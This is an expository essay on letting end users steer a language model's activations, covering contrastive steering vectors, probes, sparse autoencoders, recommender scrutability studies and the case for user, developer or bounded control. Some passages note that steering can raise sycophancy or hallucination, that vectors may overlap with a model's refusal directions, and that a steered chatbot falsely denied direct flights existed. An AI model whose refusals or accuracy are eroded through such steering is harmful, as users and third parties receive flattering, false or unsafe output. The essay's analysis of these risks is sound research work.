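# Should End Users Have Direct Control over the Internals of AI Models?

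## What it means to control a model's internals

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, running a long calculation over the text so far to produce each piece. The model's internals are the two kinds of numbers in that calculation, weights and activations. Weights are learned in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are lists of numbers the model computes afresh for each text at each layer, or stage, of the calculation. Most chatbot users never deal with either. They type a request, read the reply and, if they dislike it, type another.

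Since about 2023, researchers have had fairly simple methods for changing a model's activations while it writes, and a few have put those methods behind controls that need no technical skill. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool with sliders beside the draft. A writer who finds the draft too cold can drag a slider marked "Warmth", and the software then alters the activations and regenerates the draft without changing the prompt. Such tools are still rare. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven example interfaces that expose a model's internals. Three are for people without technical training, and only one of those lets the person change anything.

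### Developer, operator and end user

Suppose an airline puts a chat assistant in its app, using a language model it rents access to from the company that trained it. That company is the developer, which also decides what access others get to the model. The airline is the operator, because it builds a product on the developer's model. A passenger who asks the assistant about her lost suitcase is the end user.

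*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, uses an airline as an example. The airline writes a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the conversation and that the passenger may never see. In it, the airline instructs the model not to discuss the current weather, even if a passenger asks, presumably so that nobody treats the app as an authority on delays. Anthropic describes a layered arrangement in which operators, such as the airline, adjust the model's behaviour within the developer's limits, and users adjust it further within the operator's.

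All of those adjustments are made through text. Activations are harder to reach, because the passenger's phone only exchanges text with a server, where the calculation happens. Whoever runs the model can access its activations, so much of the research uses models whose weights anyone can download. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) chose the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B for their experiment in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* because they needed its activations.

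### Five depths of control

People can influence a model at several depths, from the wording of one message down to what the model learned in training.

| Depth | What the person changes | In the airline's app | Sets internals directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written request | The words of one message | "Keep it short, please" | No |
| Product setting | A menu choice that adds hidden text to the request | A switch for brief answers | No |
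| Editable user profile | A stored description of the user | The passenger deletes "travels for business" | No |
| Activation steering | The numbers the model computes as it writes | A slider for formality | Yes |
| Change to the weights | What the model learned | The airline trains its own copy on old chats | Yes |

The last column needs a qualification, because a model computes its activations from the text it reads, so every text changes them. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, observed this in a film recommender that works from a written profile of each user. When they rewrote a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, the model's internal representation of the user moved smoothly in a consistent direction. A written request therefore also changes the internals. The two deepest levels differ in that the person (or the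 software acting for her) sets the internal numbers directly, without using words that the model has to interpret.

Written instructions can also conflict with each other. ChatGPT, for instance, lets users pick a personality, but OpenAI warns that a saved memory asking for serious, professional answers may override it. A steering vector avoids this kind of conflict between instructions, though it can fail in other ways.

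A control's appearance is a poor guide to whether it acts directly on a model's internals. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus for warmth, enthusiasm, lists and emojis, each with the positions More, Default and Less. The warmth menu looks much like a slider that steers activations, but one of OpenAI's personality settings worked through text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) prints part of the system prompt behind the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor.

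In the same episode, OpenAI had also trained its models to perform the Nerdy personality well, and the training happened to reward metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As training went on, OpenAI found that creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples generated with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt was not the whole cause. A hidden prompt affects only the conversations that contain it, whereas a change to the weights affects everyone who uses that copy of the model, including people who never selected Nerdy.

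### Reading internals and changing them

A display that shows what a model has inferred about a person differs from a control that changes the inference. Huang and colleagues distinguish three activities. Inspecting leaves the internals unchanged, steering pushes behaviour up or down a continuous scale, and editing changes a specific part of the internals.

The usual tool for reading a model's internals is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and estimates whether some property is present, for example whether the user is an adult. Researchers train it on activations from texts where they already know the answer. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability.

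Chen and colleagues built probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models role-play thousands of conversations with users whose attributes were known, then trained the probes on LLaMa2Chat's activations from those conversations. On held-out synthetic conversations, the best probes identified the right category 94 to 98% of the time. The displayed results were less accurate with 19 real participants, averaging 78% after six turns of conversation for the three attributes the team could check.

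They then tried using the probes to change the model. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, so the team could push the activations along that direction and see whether the answers changed. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated answers under opposite settings and had GPT-4 judge which answer went with which setting. Pushing along the reading probes' directions worked in 80 to 93% of cases. "Control" probes, trained on activations from the end of the user's own message, worked in 93 to 100%, although they were slightly worse at reading the attributes. The direction that best detects an attribute is therefore not necessarily the one that best changes it, and an accurate display does not guarantee that the slider next to it works.

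A probe may find information about someone's gender that the model does not use for the answer at hand. Huang and colleagues point out that when software screens job applicants, detecting demographic information inside the model does not show that the information affected the recommendation. To find out whether it did, someone has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns without labels supplied in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of components, called features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and give it a name, such as "legal language". Each feature comes with a direction, so it can be used for both reading and steering. Developers have trained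 sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. However, the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts, and one concept may split across several features as the set grows. For steering, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) judges sparse autoencoders harder to evaluate than simpler methods and finds no clear advantage in comparable settings.

### How steering works

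The simpler method is subtraction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) set out the version that most later work builds on in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

1. Collect contrasting examples: one set of texts that show a trait and another set that lack it or show its opposite.
2. Run all of them through the model, record the activations at one chosen layer, and average each set separately.
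3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector *v*.
4. While the model writes a new answer, add a multiple of *v* to its activations at that layer.

If *h* is the activation the model would have had and *h′* the one it has after steering, the last step is

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

where α is the steering strength, the number that a slider can set. Positive values push towards the trait and negative values away from it.

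Suppose an activation has only two numbers. If the examples with the trait average (1.6, 1.3) and the examples without it average (1.0, 0.5), subtracting the second from the first gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the model is answering a passenger and its activation at the chosen layer is *h* = (2, 1). With α = 1, the steered activation is (2 + 0.6, 1 + 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8). With α = −1 it is (1.4, 0.2), and with α = 0 nothing changes. The later layers then process the new numbers exactly as they would have processed the old ones. A real activation is much longer, with 5,120 numbers in the model that Chen and colleagues used.

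The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share. Panickssery and colleagues made their examples from multiple-choice questions. The two examples in each pair had the same question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, "A" or "B", one of which displayed the trait. The subtraction therefore removes most of the influence of the question's subject. They averaged over many pairs to remove noise, whereas an earlier method had used a single pair. To choose the layer, they tried all of them. In the smaller of their two models, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect.

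One trait was sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. With the vector added at strength 2, the model called it a great idea when asked about a proposal to eat only dessert at every meal. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned the sugar and fat.

Users can also influence a model through the prompt, for example by writing "don't flatter me," and Panickssery and colleagues tested prompting and steering together on their larger model. For corrigibility, which means readiness to accept correction or modification, the average probability of the answer showing the trait was 0.57 with neither method. A system prompt asking for the trait raised it to 0.79, steering at strength 1 raised it to 0.83, and both together raised it to 0.93. So steering can add to what a prompt achieves alone. For sycophancy in the same test, however, the figure fell slightly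 when it should have risen, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added, despite the dessert example.

Steering also takes less computation than retraining. On the smaller model, making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) took ten minutes on two. Neither is much of an obstacle for an operator. For an end user, the time saved is probably less of a convenience than being able to undo the change by setting α back to zero, which works because steering never alters the weights.

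The result depends heavily on the strength, α. If α = 5 in the example above, the activation becomes (5, 5), and most of it comes from the vector rather than the passenger's question. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a vector for emojis and the question of what machine learning is. Too weak a push gives an answer without emojis, a suitable one gives an answer with emojis, and too strong a push gives a row of emojis and no answer.

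They generated about 1.4 million steered texts with three small models, covering 150 concepts and a wide range of strengths, and counted a text as a success if it answered the prompt coherently and also showed the concept. Between 11 and 23% succeeded, depending on the model and on how they built the vector. These rates are low partly because the range deliberately included strengths that were too low and too high. A bigger problem for anyone designing a slider is that the right strength varied from concept to concept and, to a lesser degree, from prompt to prompt. On two of the models, vectors taken from probes also needed roughly twenty times the strength of vectors made by subtraction. A setting of 8 therefore has no fixed meaning, and somebody has to decide what strengths the ends of the slider represent.

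Each slider also needs a label. In the method of Panickssery and colleagues, a researcher names the trait before collecting examples. DimSteer, the tool with the "Warmth" slider, instead has the model answer the same prompt several times, finds the one to three directions along which the activations of those answers differ most, and has a second language model name them. Mallavarapu and Gu call the resulting sliders "interface hypotheses" because the names may be wrong or a direction may mix several qualities. Hand-picked examples carry a milder form of the same risk. If the warm examples also happen to be longer than the cold ones, the vector will capture some length as well as warmth, and a slider marked "Warmth" will also lengthen the answers. Changes in behaviour that the label does not mention are side effects, and some matter more than length. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time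 Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, note that vectors for unrelated traits can overlap with the directions by which a model refuses harmful requests.

### Why recommenders are the nearest comparison

Few members of the public have steered a language model's activations, so there is little direct evidence on how they fare. Researchers have spent much longer studying an older technology that has given ordinary people controls over how a machine represents them.

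A recommender system picks existing items, such as films, songs or products, that a particular person is likely to want, usually based on what that person watched, bought or rated before. Many recommenders store each user as a list of numbers that people can't interpret. This puts the user in much the same position as someone talking to a chatbot, because the system builds a representation of her and acts on it without showing it to her.

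A scrutable system lets users read and correct its profile of them. *Evaluating Three Scrutability and Three Privacy User Privileges* applied this idea outside recommenders, to a service that passes people's profiles from shops and social networks to educational software, and tested a prototype with 107 users. In recommenders, the readable profile at first consisted of keywords or tags. Users could face too many tags, and designers have since moved towards short summaries in ordinary prose, according to *Audio Prototypical Network For Controllable Music Recommendation* (2025). *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes a recent system of this type, in which users can correct an outdated inference or temporarily ask for a mood or genre that their history would not suggest.

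Recommender systems raise an older version of the question about language models. A company trains a model, the model builds a profile of a user, and designers have to decide whether the user may change it. Researchers can also measure the results cleanly. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) give a recommender 100 films to rank, half of which fit some description. They then edit the user's profile to ask for more or less of that description and check whether the matching films rise or fall in the ranking.

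That neatness is possible because a recommender chooses among things that already exist, so the worst a badly judged edit can do is order them poorly. A language model composes its answer and increasingly takes actions as well, so an edit can lead it to say or do something that was not among any existing set of options. When Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about transport to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set its internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said that there were no direct flights. A recommender might have ranked the direct flights lower, but it could not have denied that they existed.

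The controls also act on different parts of the system. Most recommender controls change stated preferences or the ranking itself. The edits that Zhou and colleagues test add a sentence to a written profile or rewrite it, without directly controlling how the model uses the new text, so they belong in the third row of the table above. We can therefore learn a good deal from recommenders about whether people want controls, use them and benefit from them, but much less about what happens inside a language model when someone adds a vector to its activations.

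### Perceived and actual control

The case for scrutability has often rested on how people feel. *Human Computer Interaction*, from ERCIM, a European consortium of computing research institutes, gives users' ability to feel in control as the strongest reason for it. That is a reasonable aim, but feeling in control is different from being in control. Perceived control is how far users feel that they determine what the system does, which researchers measure by asking them. Actual control is how far a user's setting changes what the system does, which researchers measure by running the system with and without the setting and comparing the results.

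A placebo control is a setting that appears to work but does not do what its label says. For example, the airline's app might have a slider for detail that, because of a programming error, is connected to nothing. A passenger turns it up and asks a complicated question about connecting flights. The answer is long because the question was complicated, but she concludes that the slider works, so her perceived control is high even though her actual control is zero.

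This gap can appear even without a programming error. After editing their film recommender's written profiles, Mamie and van den Bergh steered its activations directly, from romance towards crime. The probability that the user preferred crime, as estimated by a probe reading those activations, rose from 6% to 100%. Anyone who judged by the edited profile, or by a dashboard built on the probe, would have believed that the edit had worked. Yet the crime films' average place in the ranking moved by at most 0.2 positions out of 330. The researchers attribute this to the way the system had learned to predict ratings. They found that a recommender trained to rank items was much better at telling one user's tastes from another's, so the result does not show that editable profiles fail in general. They did not ask users how the edits felt.

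Now suppose the airline repairs its slider, and a passenger sets it to "brief" and forgets about it. For months she gets shorter answers than she otherwise would, and she thinks the airline is being curt. She has actual control but does not perceive it. Something similar happens without a slider whenever a chatbot adapts to clues in a person's wording. Some participants in the study by Chen and colleagues were surprised to learn that the chatbot had an internal model of them at all. Their words had been shaping that model, and through it the advice they got, before they saw a dashboard.

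## Three views on who should hold the controls

People who learn that a chatbot has formed a picture of them may want to change it, or at least see it. The passenger using the airline's app can do neither, and there are roughly three views on what the airline should offer her. Under user control, she would be able to see and change what the model represents, especially about her. Under developer control, only developers and qualified researchers would change a model's internals, and everyone else would give the model instructions in words. Under bounded control, she would get a few tested sliders, within limits set by the developer and the airline.

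Advocates have argued for user control at length, some for more than twenty years. The cases for the other two views rest more on the cautions researchers include in their steering papers, and on the reasoning those cautions suggest.

### The case for user control

An early form of the argument concerned educational software, since many teaching programs kept a "learner model", a record of what each student seemed to know and how they liked to work, and adapted lessons to it. In *Learner Control* (2001), Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, thought it inconsistent to ask students to take responsibility for their learning and then expect them to put up with a program they could not understand. She gave several reasons for opening the learner model to students. It holds their personal information, so they should have access to it and control over it. They can also check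 whether it is correct, which matters because critics complained that such programs inferred too much from too little. Programmers become more accountable if they know that students will look. Students can also use the program's estimate of their knowledge to plan their work.

To check a system's conclusion about them, users need to see the evidence behind it. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, describes Jane, who opens a personalised newspaper and might wonder why it treats her as someone who likes Flipper films. She may have given high ratings to several children's films about animals, or an online shop may have passed on her orders, and she needs a record of the evidence to find out which. In support, Kay cites the 1995 European data protection directive, which required personal data to be provided in "intelligible form" along with any available information about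 its source.

Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, give an invented but plausible example of a wrong inference. A viewer likes *The Shawshank Redemption*, so the recommender concludes that she enjoys films about prison and offers her *The Green Mile* and *Felon*. She rewrites her profile to say that she likes dramas about unique personalities, adds some other preferences, and gets *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival* instead. More computing would not necessarily have shown which feature of the first film she liked, but she could explain it in a sentence.

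Radlinski and colleagues also point out that a profile inferred from behaviour describes what a person has done, but she may want something else from now on. Her interests may have shifted with a new relationship, or she may want to start watching better films than she usually does. A passing interest can also fill her recommendations long after she has lost it.

People also differ in ways that no default setting can fit. Kay describes teaching software that let students choose among simulated classmates of varying ability. Some students, but not all, preferred a classmate who worked slowly, hesitated and made mistakes to a more competent one. People probably differ as much in how often they want to be asked. Jameson, in *User Modeling Meets Usability Goals*, describes a tradeoff between controllability and obtrusiveness, because a program that checks with the user before each change gives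 her more control but interrupts her more often.

A related argument is that many preferences are hard to put into words. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) uses the request "I want to treat myself!", which calls for different suggestions depending on whether the person likes luxury or is on a budget. In its design, steering sets the lasting preference and the prompt adds the immediate need. The example is weaker than it looks, because a stored note reading "on a budget" could convey the same preference. Preferences of degree support the argument better. Someone may want replies that are slightly less formal but not chatty, and recognise the right level without being able to describe it. A slider lets them find that level by trying different settings.

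*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) extends the discussion to the inside of a neural network, where the profile wasn't written by anyone and can't simply be read. It starts with ordinary machines such as cars and ovens, which have fuel gauges and thermometers because people use a machine more safely when they know something about its state. For AI systems, it proposes displaying two things above all. The "user model" is the network's representation of the person it is talking to. The "system model" is its representation of itself, including, for example, whether it is writing fiction or a newspaper article.

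Viégas and Wattenberg's best example comes from Portuguese, in which a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms with a user who wanted help choosing clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. In English, she would not have noticed the guess. They also argue that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and that this matters more when the stakes are higher. In 2023 they called their argument "tentative and untested", and they had no specific evidence that any large system contained a model of its user. A year later they were part of the team that found one and built the dashboard described by Chen and colleagues.

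Asking a chatbot what it has assumed about its user may not be enough. Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that people learn a good deal from a smile or drumming fingers, even when the other person can talk. Their *Dashboards for AI* (2025) adds that there may be information about a system's internal processes that it "cannot or will not express". Chen and colleagues gave a similar reason for building their dashboard, which is that language models explain their own output unreliably and often produce convincing but false accounts.

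The arguments so far support letting users see a model's internals. To extend the case to changing them, Viégas and Wattenberg point to early aviation, where the artificial horizon and the altimeter made aircraft safer and easier to control. But both instruments are displays that helped pilots make better use of controls the aircraft already had, so the comparison supports a readout more clearly than it supports a slider.

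In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) review research on how people use transparent systems. They report that transparency without control frustrates users, and that control can't be satisfying without transparency. They also cite a warning that information people can neither act on nor contest may create a false sense of responsibility and agency. If the airline's app displayed "low income" beside the passenger's chat and gave her no way to change it, she would know about the mistake but still get advice based on it.

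Advocates of user control also think experts will not find every problem by themselves. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internals mean, aims to make networks safer and more effective. In a 2024 talk, *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas argued that the field can achieve this only if its results are accessible to lay users as well as experts. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, describes the dashboard's sliders as a way for users to question and experiment with the model as well as correct it. For example, a woman can set the gender slider to "male" and repeat her question to see whether men get different advice. The idea has also spread beyond this group. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists end users among the audiences for such research and says they need it to provide interfaces for steering a model's behaviour.

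The arguments for user control support some controls better than others, though. Kay and Radlinski and colleagues were writing about stored profiles, and their strongest arguments, which concern personal information and the correction of errors, apply to what a system represents about the user. These arguments support a slider for inferred age or income fairly well, but they offer little support for one that makes the model more confident, because the model's confidence is not a fact about the user.

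### The case for developer control

One argument for keeping internals away from users is that users lack the competence to control them. According to Liao and Wortman Vaughan, even a model's creators cannot fully anticipate its capabilities until they see how it responds to a given input. Steering adds another unknown, which is how strongly to apply it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing the strength as ad hoc tuning. If specialists rely on trial and error, a user such as a passenger with a lost suitcase is unlikely to do better.

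An old experiment suggests that people can struggle with far simpler controls. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* tested Tutor3, a scrutable teaching system from the University of Sydney that added or removed passages in an introductory Unix course. The system's only information about each student was her answers to eight questions. The screen displayed a message that she could change her answers, and therefore the lessons, at any time. After filling in the form, one of the five participants still believed that they could not influence the lessons. Another thought it might be possible but did not know how, and a third did not at first realise that they could change their answers later. Three of the five needed help to find the link that explained how a page had adapted to them.

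The researchers concluded that scrutability is "quite difficult to support". The study had only five participants, and four of them managed to change the profile when asked to, so the difficulty was mostly in finding and understanding the controls. But the participants only had to understand eight answers they had given themselves, whereas the directions inside a language model have labels that somebody else chose. Kay saw that people may not understand such labels either. For example, a student who finds "minuend" in her mathematics profile can't do much with it if she doesn't know that it means the number from which another is subtracted.

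Supporters of user control reply that people learn by trying things. Kay wanted students to run "what-if" experiments on their own learner models, for example by pretending to know far more than they did, with an easy way to undo the changes. Steering suits this well, since *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes it as local and reversible. But people will undo a change only if they notice the problem it caused. Someone who set Chen and colleagues' chatbot to low socioeconomic status in the hope of cheaper suggestions would have had no particular reason to doubt it when it said there were no direct flights to Hawaii. *From Weights to Activations* also warns that such interventions can give "a misleading sense of understanding or control".

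Undoing a setting also does nothing for people it has already harmed. Suppose a landlord uses a chatbot to write a reference for a former tenant and turns up a slider marked "Frank". If the slider also makes the text harsher than the facts warrant, the tenant could lose her next flat because of a setting she never saw. Liao and Wortman Vaughan count people like her, who are described in a text they had no part in writing, among those a model affects.

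Some users will also want harmful results. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) notes that the techniques used to reduce sycophancy or hallucination (confident invention of facts) can also increase them, and that an effective intervention is not necessarily beneficial. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) asks for evaluation across diverse tasks, open reporting of side effects and "responsible access controls for deployment". The last recommendation is close to developer control, although bounded control would also satisfy it.

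In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a readout might help a malicious user push a chatbot towards a bad internal state, but they expect the benefits to outweigh this. They compare the readout to a speedometer, which may tempt a driver to see how fast the car will go but is still worth having. This is a fair argument for readouts, but a steering control is more like the accelerator, and they offer no similar argument for it. However, a determined person with some technical skill can download an open model and steer that, so keeping sliders out of the airline's app would mainly prevent accidents and casual misuse.

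The argument from responsibility is easiest to see when something goes wrong. Suppose the app has a slider marked "Reassuring". A passenger turns it up, asks whether forty minutes is enough to change planes, is told that it is plenty, and misses her flight. The developer can say that its model gave a cautious answer at the default setting. The airline can say that she moved the slider, and she can say that there was nothing about accuracy on the label. Each has a case, but the passenger bears the consequences. Liao and Wortman Vaughan report a similar worry that companies can use transparency to shift accountability and burdens onto users, most heavily onto those without technical training.

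Kay expected openness to make programmers more accountable, and both may be right. People who can inspect a system can see the choices its builders made, but if they can also change its settings, the builders can blame them. A chatbot could help by keeping a log of who set which slider and when, much as Kay proposed that a teaching system keep what a student says about herself separate from what the system has observed. The log would show who moved the "Reassuring" slider, but people would still have to decide who should pay for the new ticket.

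The last argument for developer control is that users lose very little by it, because they can already instruct a model in plain language. Anyone can write "be blunter" or "I am not a student", and can read the sentence back later. Some of the best support comes from advocates of scrutability such as Radlinski and colleagues, who object to "mathematically convenient numerical representations" because people cannot easily interpret them. They say that such representations are unlikely to help a user even if she can see them, and propose a short written profile instead. Zhou and colleagues report that most studies of recommenders built on written profiles found them about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate.

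Supporters of user control object that such restrictions are paternalistic, meaning that they override a person's choice for her own good. The objection is reasonable when only the user bears the consequences. If she makes her own birthday poem worse with a slider, it is hard to see why a developer should stop her. The objection doesn't apply to the tenant's case, where the restriction protects someone else. The missed flight is less clear, because the passenger chose more reassuring answers but did not choose less accurate ones. A developer who withholds the slider is therefore not exactly overriding her choice. She could reply that this is a reason to label the slider "may be less accurate".

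Kay asked whether designers can trust users with control, since users might enter false information, sabotage the program or spoil it by accident. She answered that users have considerable control anyway. Some students using an early coaching program called WEST, for example, stopped playing its game properly and made moves just to find out how the program worked. Kay concluded that because nobody can teach a student who won't cooperate, "we have no choice but to trust the learner with control." Her argument works better for teaching than for a chatbot, which can produce a damaging letter about a tenant without the tenant's cooperation.

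### The case for bounded control

Bounded control divides control according to what each party knows. The passenger knows what sort of answer she wants but can't know what else a vector does. A developer can get some idea by running thousands of test questions. So the developer would test a set of vectors and fix a safe range for each, the airline would choose those that suit its app, and the passenger would set them as she liked within those ranges.

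*Steerable Chatbots* shows how a designer might find a usable range of steering strengths. The researchers steered several models at different strengths and measured how strongly the answers expressed a preference. They also measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable as language and so gives a rough warning that steering has begun to break it. After adjusting for perplexity, they found that the preference grew almost in proportion to the strength within a certain range, and that the effect was much lower outside it. They used only this "functional range" of each model in all later experiments. A designer could limit a slider to that range, so that a user who drags it all the way still gets readable text. But readable text can be inaccurate, so this range is only a start. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) recommends that practical systems add task-specific safety checks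 and tests for unintended changes in behaviour.

Viégas and Wattenberg start from the case for user control and reach a similar view. They call speedometers and speed limits "a perfect pairing of instrumentation and regulation". They expect AI dashboards to lead to standards too, and they ask what limits society would accept. But they argue that the display comes first, because it is hard to develop a shared sense of where the limits should be unless users can see something of the internal processes.

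A supporter of user control can still object that this is a milder form of paternalism. Developers would decide which traits get a slider, and they would presumably pick warmth and length because those offend nobody. The model's estimate of a passenger's income is more embarrassing to display, but it is what she has most reason to correct, and sliders for harmless styles would not let her correct it.

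Part of the reply is that somebody has to choose what to display, because a model with billions of weights represents far more than a screen can hold. Viégas and Wattenberg themselves regard this choice as the designer's most important decision. They would not show everything that is useful. Displaying an inferred gender raises well-known problems, and a programmer might feel insulted by an accurate estimate of her skill. They suggest asking whether the information is true, necessary and kind, three tests taken from a saying about speech. Also, limits that protect people other than the user are not paternalistic.

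This does not fully answer the objection, because the company that chooses the sliders also has a reputation to protect. A fairer arrangement might treat facts about the user differently from style. She could always see and correct the system's assumptions about her, and the limits would apply to how far she can adjust everything else. Even then, corrections would have to work without side effects, and the Hawaii example shows that changing one fact about the user can alter what the chatbot says about airline timetables.

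Supporters of developer control object from the other side that no test covers every combination of settings. If a user moves several sliders, the software adds all the vectors at once:

*h′* = *h* + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + α₃*v*₃ + …

Ten sliders with five positions each allow 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A developer who moves one slider at a time, leaving the others at their defaults, covers 41 of them. Testing every combination that moves exactly two sliders adds another 720. Almost all the combinations a user might choose remain untested, and two vectors that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

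The simplest reply is to offer fewer sliders. With three sliders of five positions each, a developer could test all 125 combinations. Another is to limit the total push. Two vectors of length 1, both set to full strength, combine into a push of length 2 if they point the same way and about 1.4 if they are at right angles. The software can calculate this length before the model writes anything and shrink the push if it exceeds the tested length.

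A cap of that kind limits how far the activations move but not in which direction. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* argues that many steering methods implicitly assume every direction is equally safe to disturb, when some are much more harmful to disturb than others. A short push in an untested direction could therefore do more damage than a longer one in a familiar direction. The paper's method looks for the least disruptive change that still has the intended effect. This should help, but someone must still estimate which directions are the harmful ones.

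Testing can miss damage even when there is only one slider in one position. *How Far Can You Steer?* found that a fixed setting could pass the tests chosen to protect the model's abilities and still damage abilities those tests didn't cover. The passenger's question may be unlike anything in the developer's tests.

Supporters of bounded control can answer that nobody has tested every prompt a passenger might type either, and the possible prompts far outnumber the positions of ten sliders. Developers release chatbots anyway, watch for problems and correct them, and *How Far Can You Steer?* calls for broader monitoring of abilities when anyone deploys steering. This seems to me a good answer to the demand for complete testing, which no product could meet. But the two risks may still differ in size, because developers train and test their models on text, and a steered activation may be further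 from anything in that training than even a very strange sentence would be.

### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, and experiments will not settle that part. Kay thinks that people are entitled to control information about themselves, and that would hold even if most of them never used the controls. Perhaps few would use them. Of the 113 students who registered with the first version of the Sydney teaching system, 29% explored how it adapted to them, and 27% of those (about nine people) checked what it had put in or left out. Kay accepts that learners may ignore such controls for long periods, but insists that when they want to take control, "this should be possible". Much of the rest of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer.

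Whether controls improve results matters most to people who want users to have them for practical reasons. If viewers who edit their profiles get better recommendations, that is a reason to offer controls even if users have no right to them, but if they do more work for the same recommendations, the only argument left is that users are entitled to control. Kay herself called evaluation critical, because the expected benefits of learner control might not appear.

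The reply that users can experiment and undo their mistakes assumes that they can tell whether a control works. A user who can't distinguish a working slider from a placebo won't discover that a slider is mislabeled by trying it, and she may trust the answers more because she thinks she has adjusted them. In that case, user control would need the kind of independent checks that bounded control already includes. If people do notice when a control fails, the competence argument is much weaker.

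Users seem to lose little under developer control only if access to internals would give them nothing beyond what prompting does. Panickssery and colleagues got mixed results when they tested steering alongside prompting. A slider that only does what a written instruction can do is hard to justify if it adds any risk. But users would gain something they now lack if a slider could hold a preference steady over a long conversation or set a degree that words can't specify.

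Bounded control depends most on whether developers can contain side effects. If testing a slider over a limited range reliably keeps its effects close to what its label describes, developers could widen the range and add more sliders until users had nearly all the control that supporters of user control want. If sliders keep causing damage that the tests missed, each safe range will shrink, and users may end up with sliders that hardly change anything.

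## Whether adjustable recommenders give people better recommendations

Suppose a listener asks a music service for fewer slow songs and then says her playlist has improved. The new songs may suit her taste better. She may also have learned how the service picks songs, and judge its choices more favorably because she understands them. Or she may like the playlist more simply because she helped shape it.

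These possible benefits support different conclusions about who should hold the controls. If adjustable recommenders give people recommendations that fit them better, that would favour giving users working controls. If people mainly gain understanding, a display of how the system works might be enough, which a supporter of developer control could accept. If they only enjoy having chosen, a control that did nothing would please them just as much.

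Most studies of adjustable recommenders report that people liked the controls and the results. But the raters usually knew they had just adjusted the system, so it is hard to tell how much they liked the recommendations themselves and how much they liked having control.

### Adjusting the weight of bands and friends

*Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2012) came closer than most studies to separating control from understanding. It tested a version of TasteWeights, a program that recommends bands that a user's Facebook friends like. The program weights each friend by how much their "likes" overlap with the user's, then scores each band by adding up the weights of the friends who like it. If two friends with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 like a band, it scores 0.9.

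The researchers divided the 267 participants into three groups for the control stage. One group adjusted the weights of bands they had liked, another adjusted the weights of their friends, and a third group skipped the stage. Everyone then looked at ten recommendations. Some saw only a list, while others saw a graph whose lines connected each band to the friends and likes that led to its recommendation. Because the researchers varied the two stages separately, they could estimate the effect of each. Participants then rated each band out of five stars and answered a questionnaire.

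Both the controls and the graph improved people's opinion of the system. The researchers' explanation is that being able to adjust or inspect the system helped people understand it, which made them feel more in control. Feeling more in control led them to think the recommendations were better, which made them more satisfied. Adjusting friends' weights raised understanding by 0.58 standard deviations. Adjusting bands' weights raised it by 0.39, which fell just short of statistical significance. The graph raised satisfaction by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the list-only group to about its 66th percentile.

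The graph did this without changing any recommendations, so a better fit cannot explain its effect. People who saw it said they already knew more of the bands, which may partly explain the effect. A friend's name beside a band could remind someone of hearing it at that friend's house. The researchers mention that people may instead feel they ought to know a band if all their friends do.

The evidence for the later links in the chain is weaker than the evidence for the first. The researchers could decide who got controls but not who felt in control, so they inferred the later links from answers that each person gave in the same questionnaire. Someone who enjoyed the program may have rated everything highly. The researchers' model accounted for only 15% of the variation in understanding and 70% of the variation in satisfaction, but it predicted satisfaction mostly from people's other opinions.

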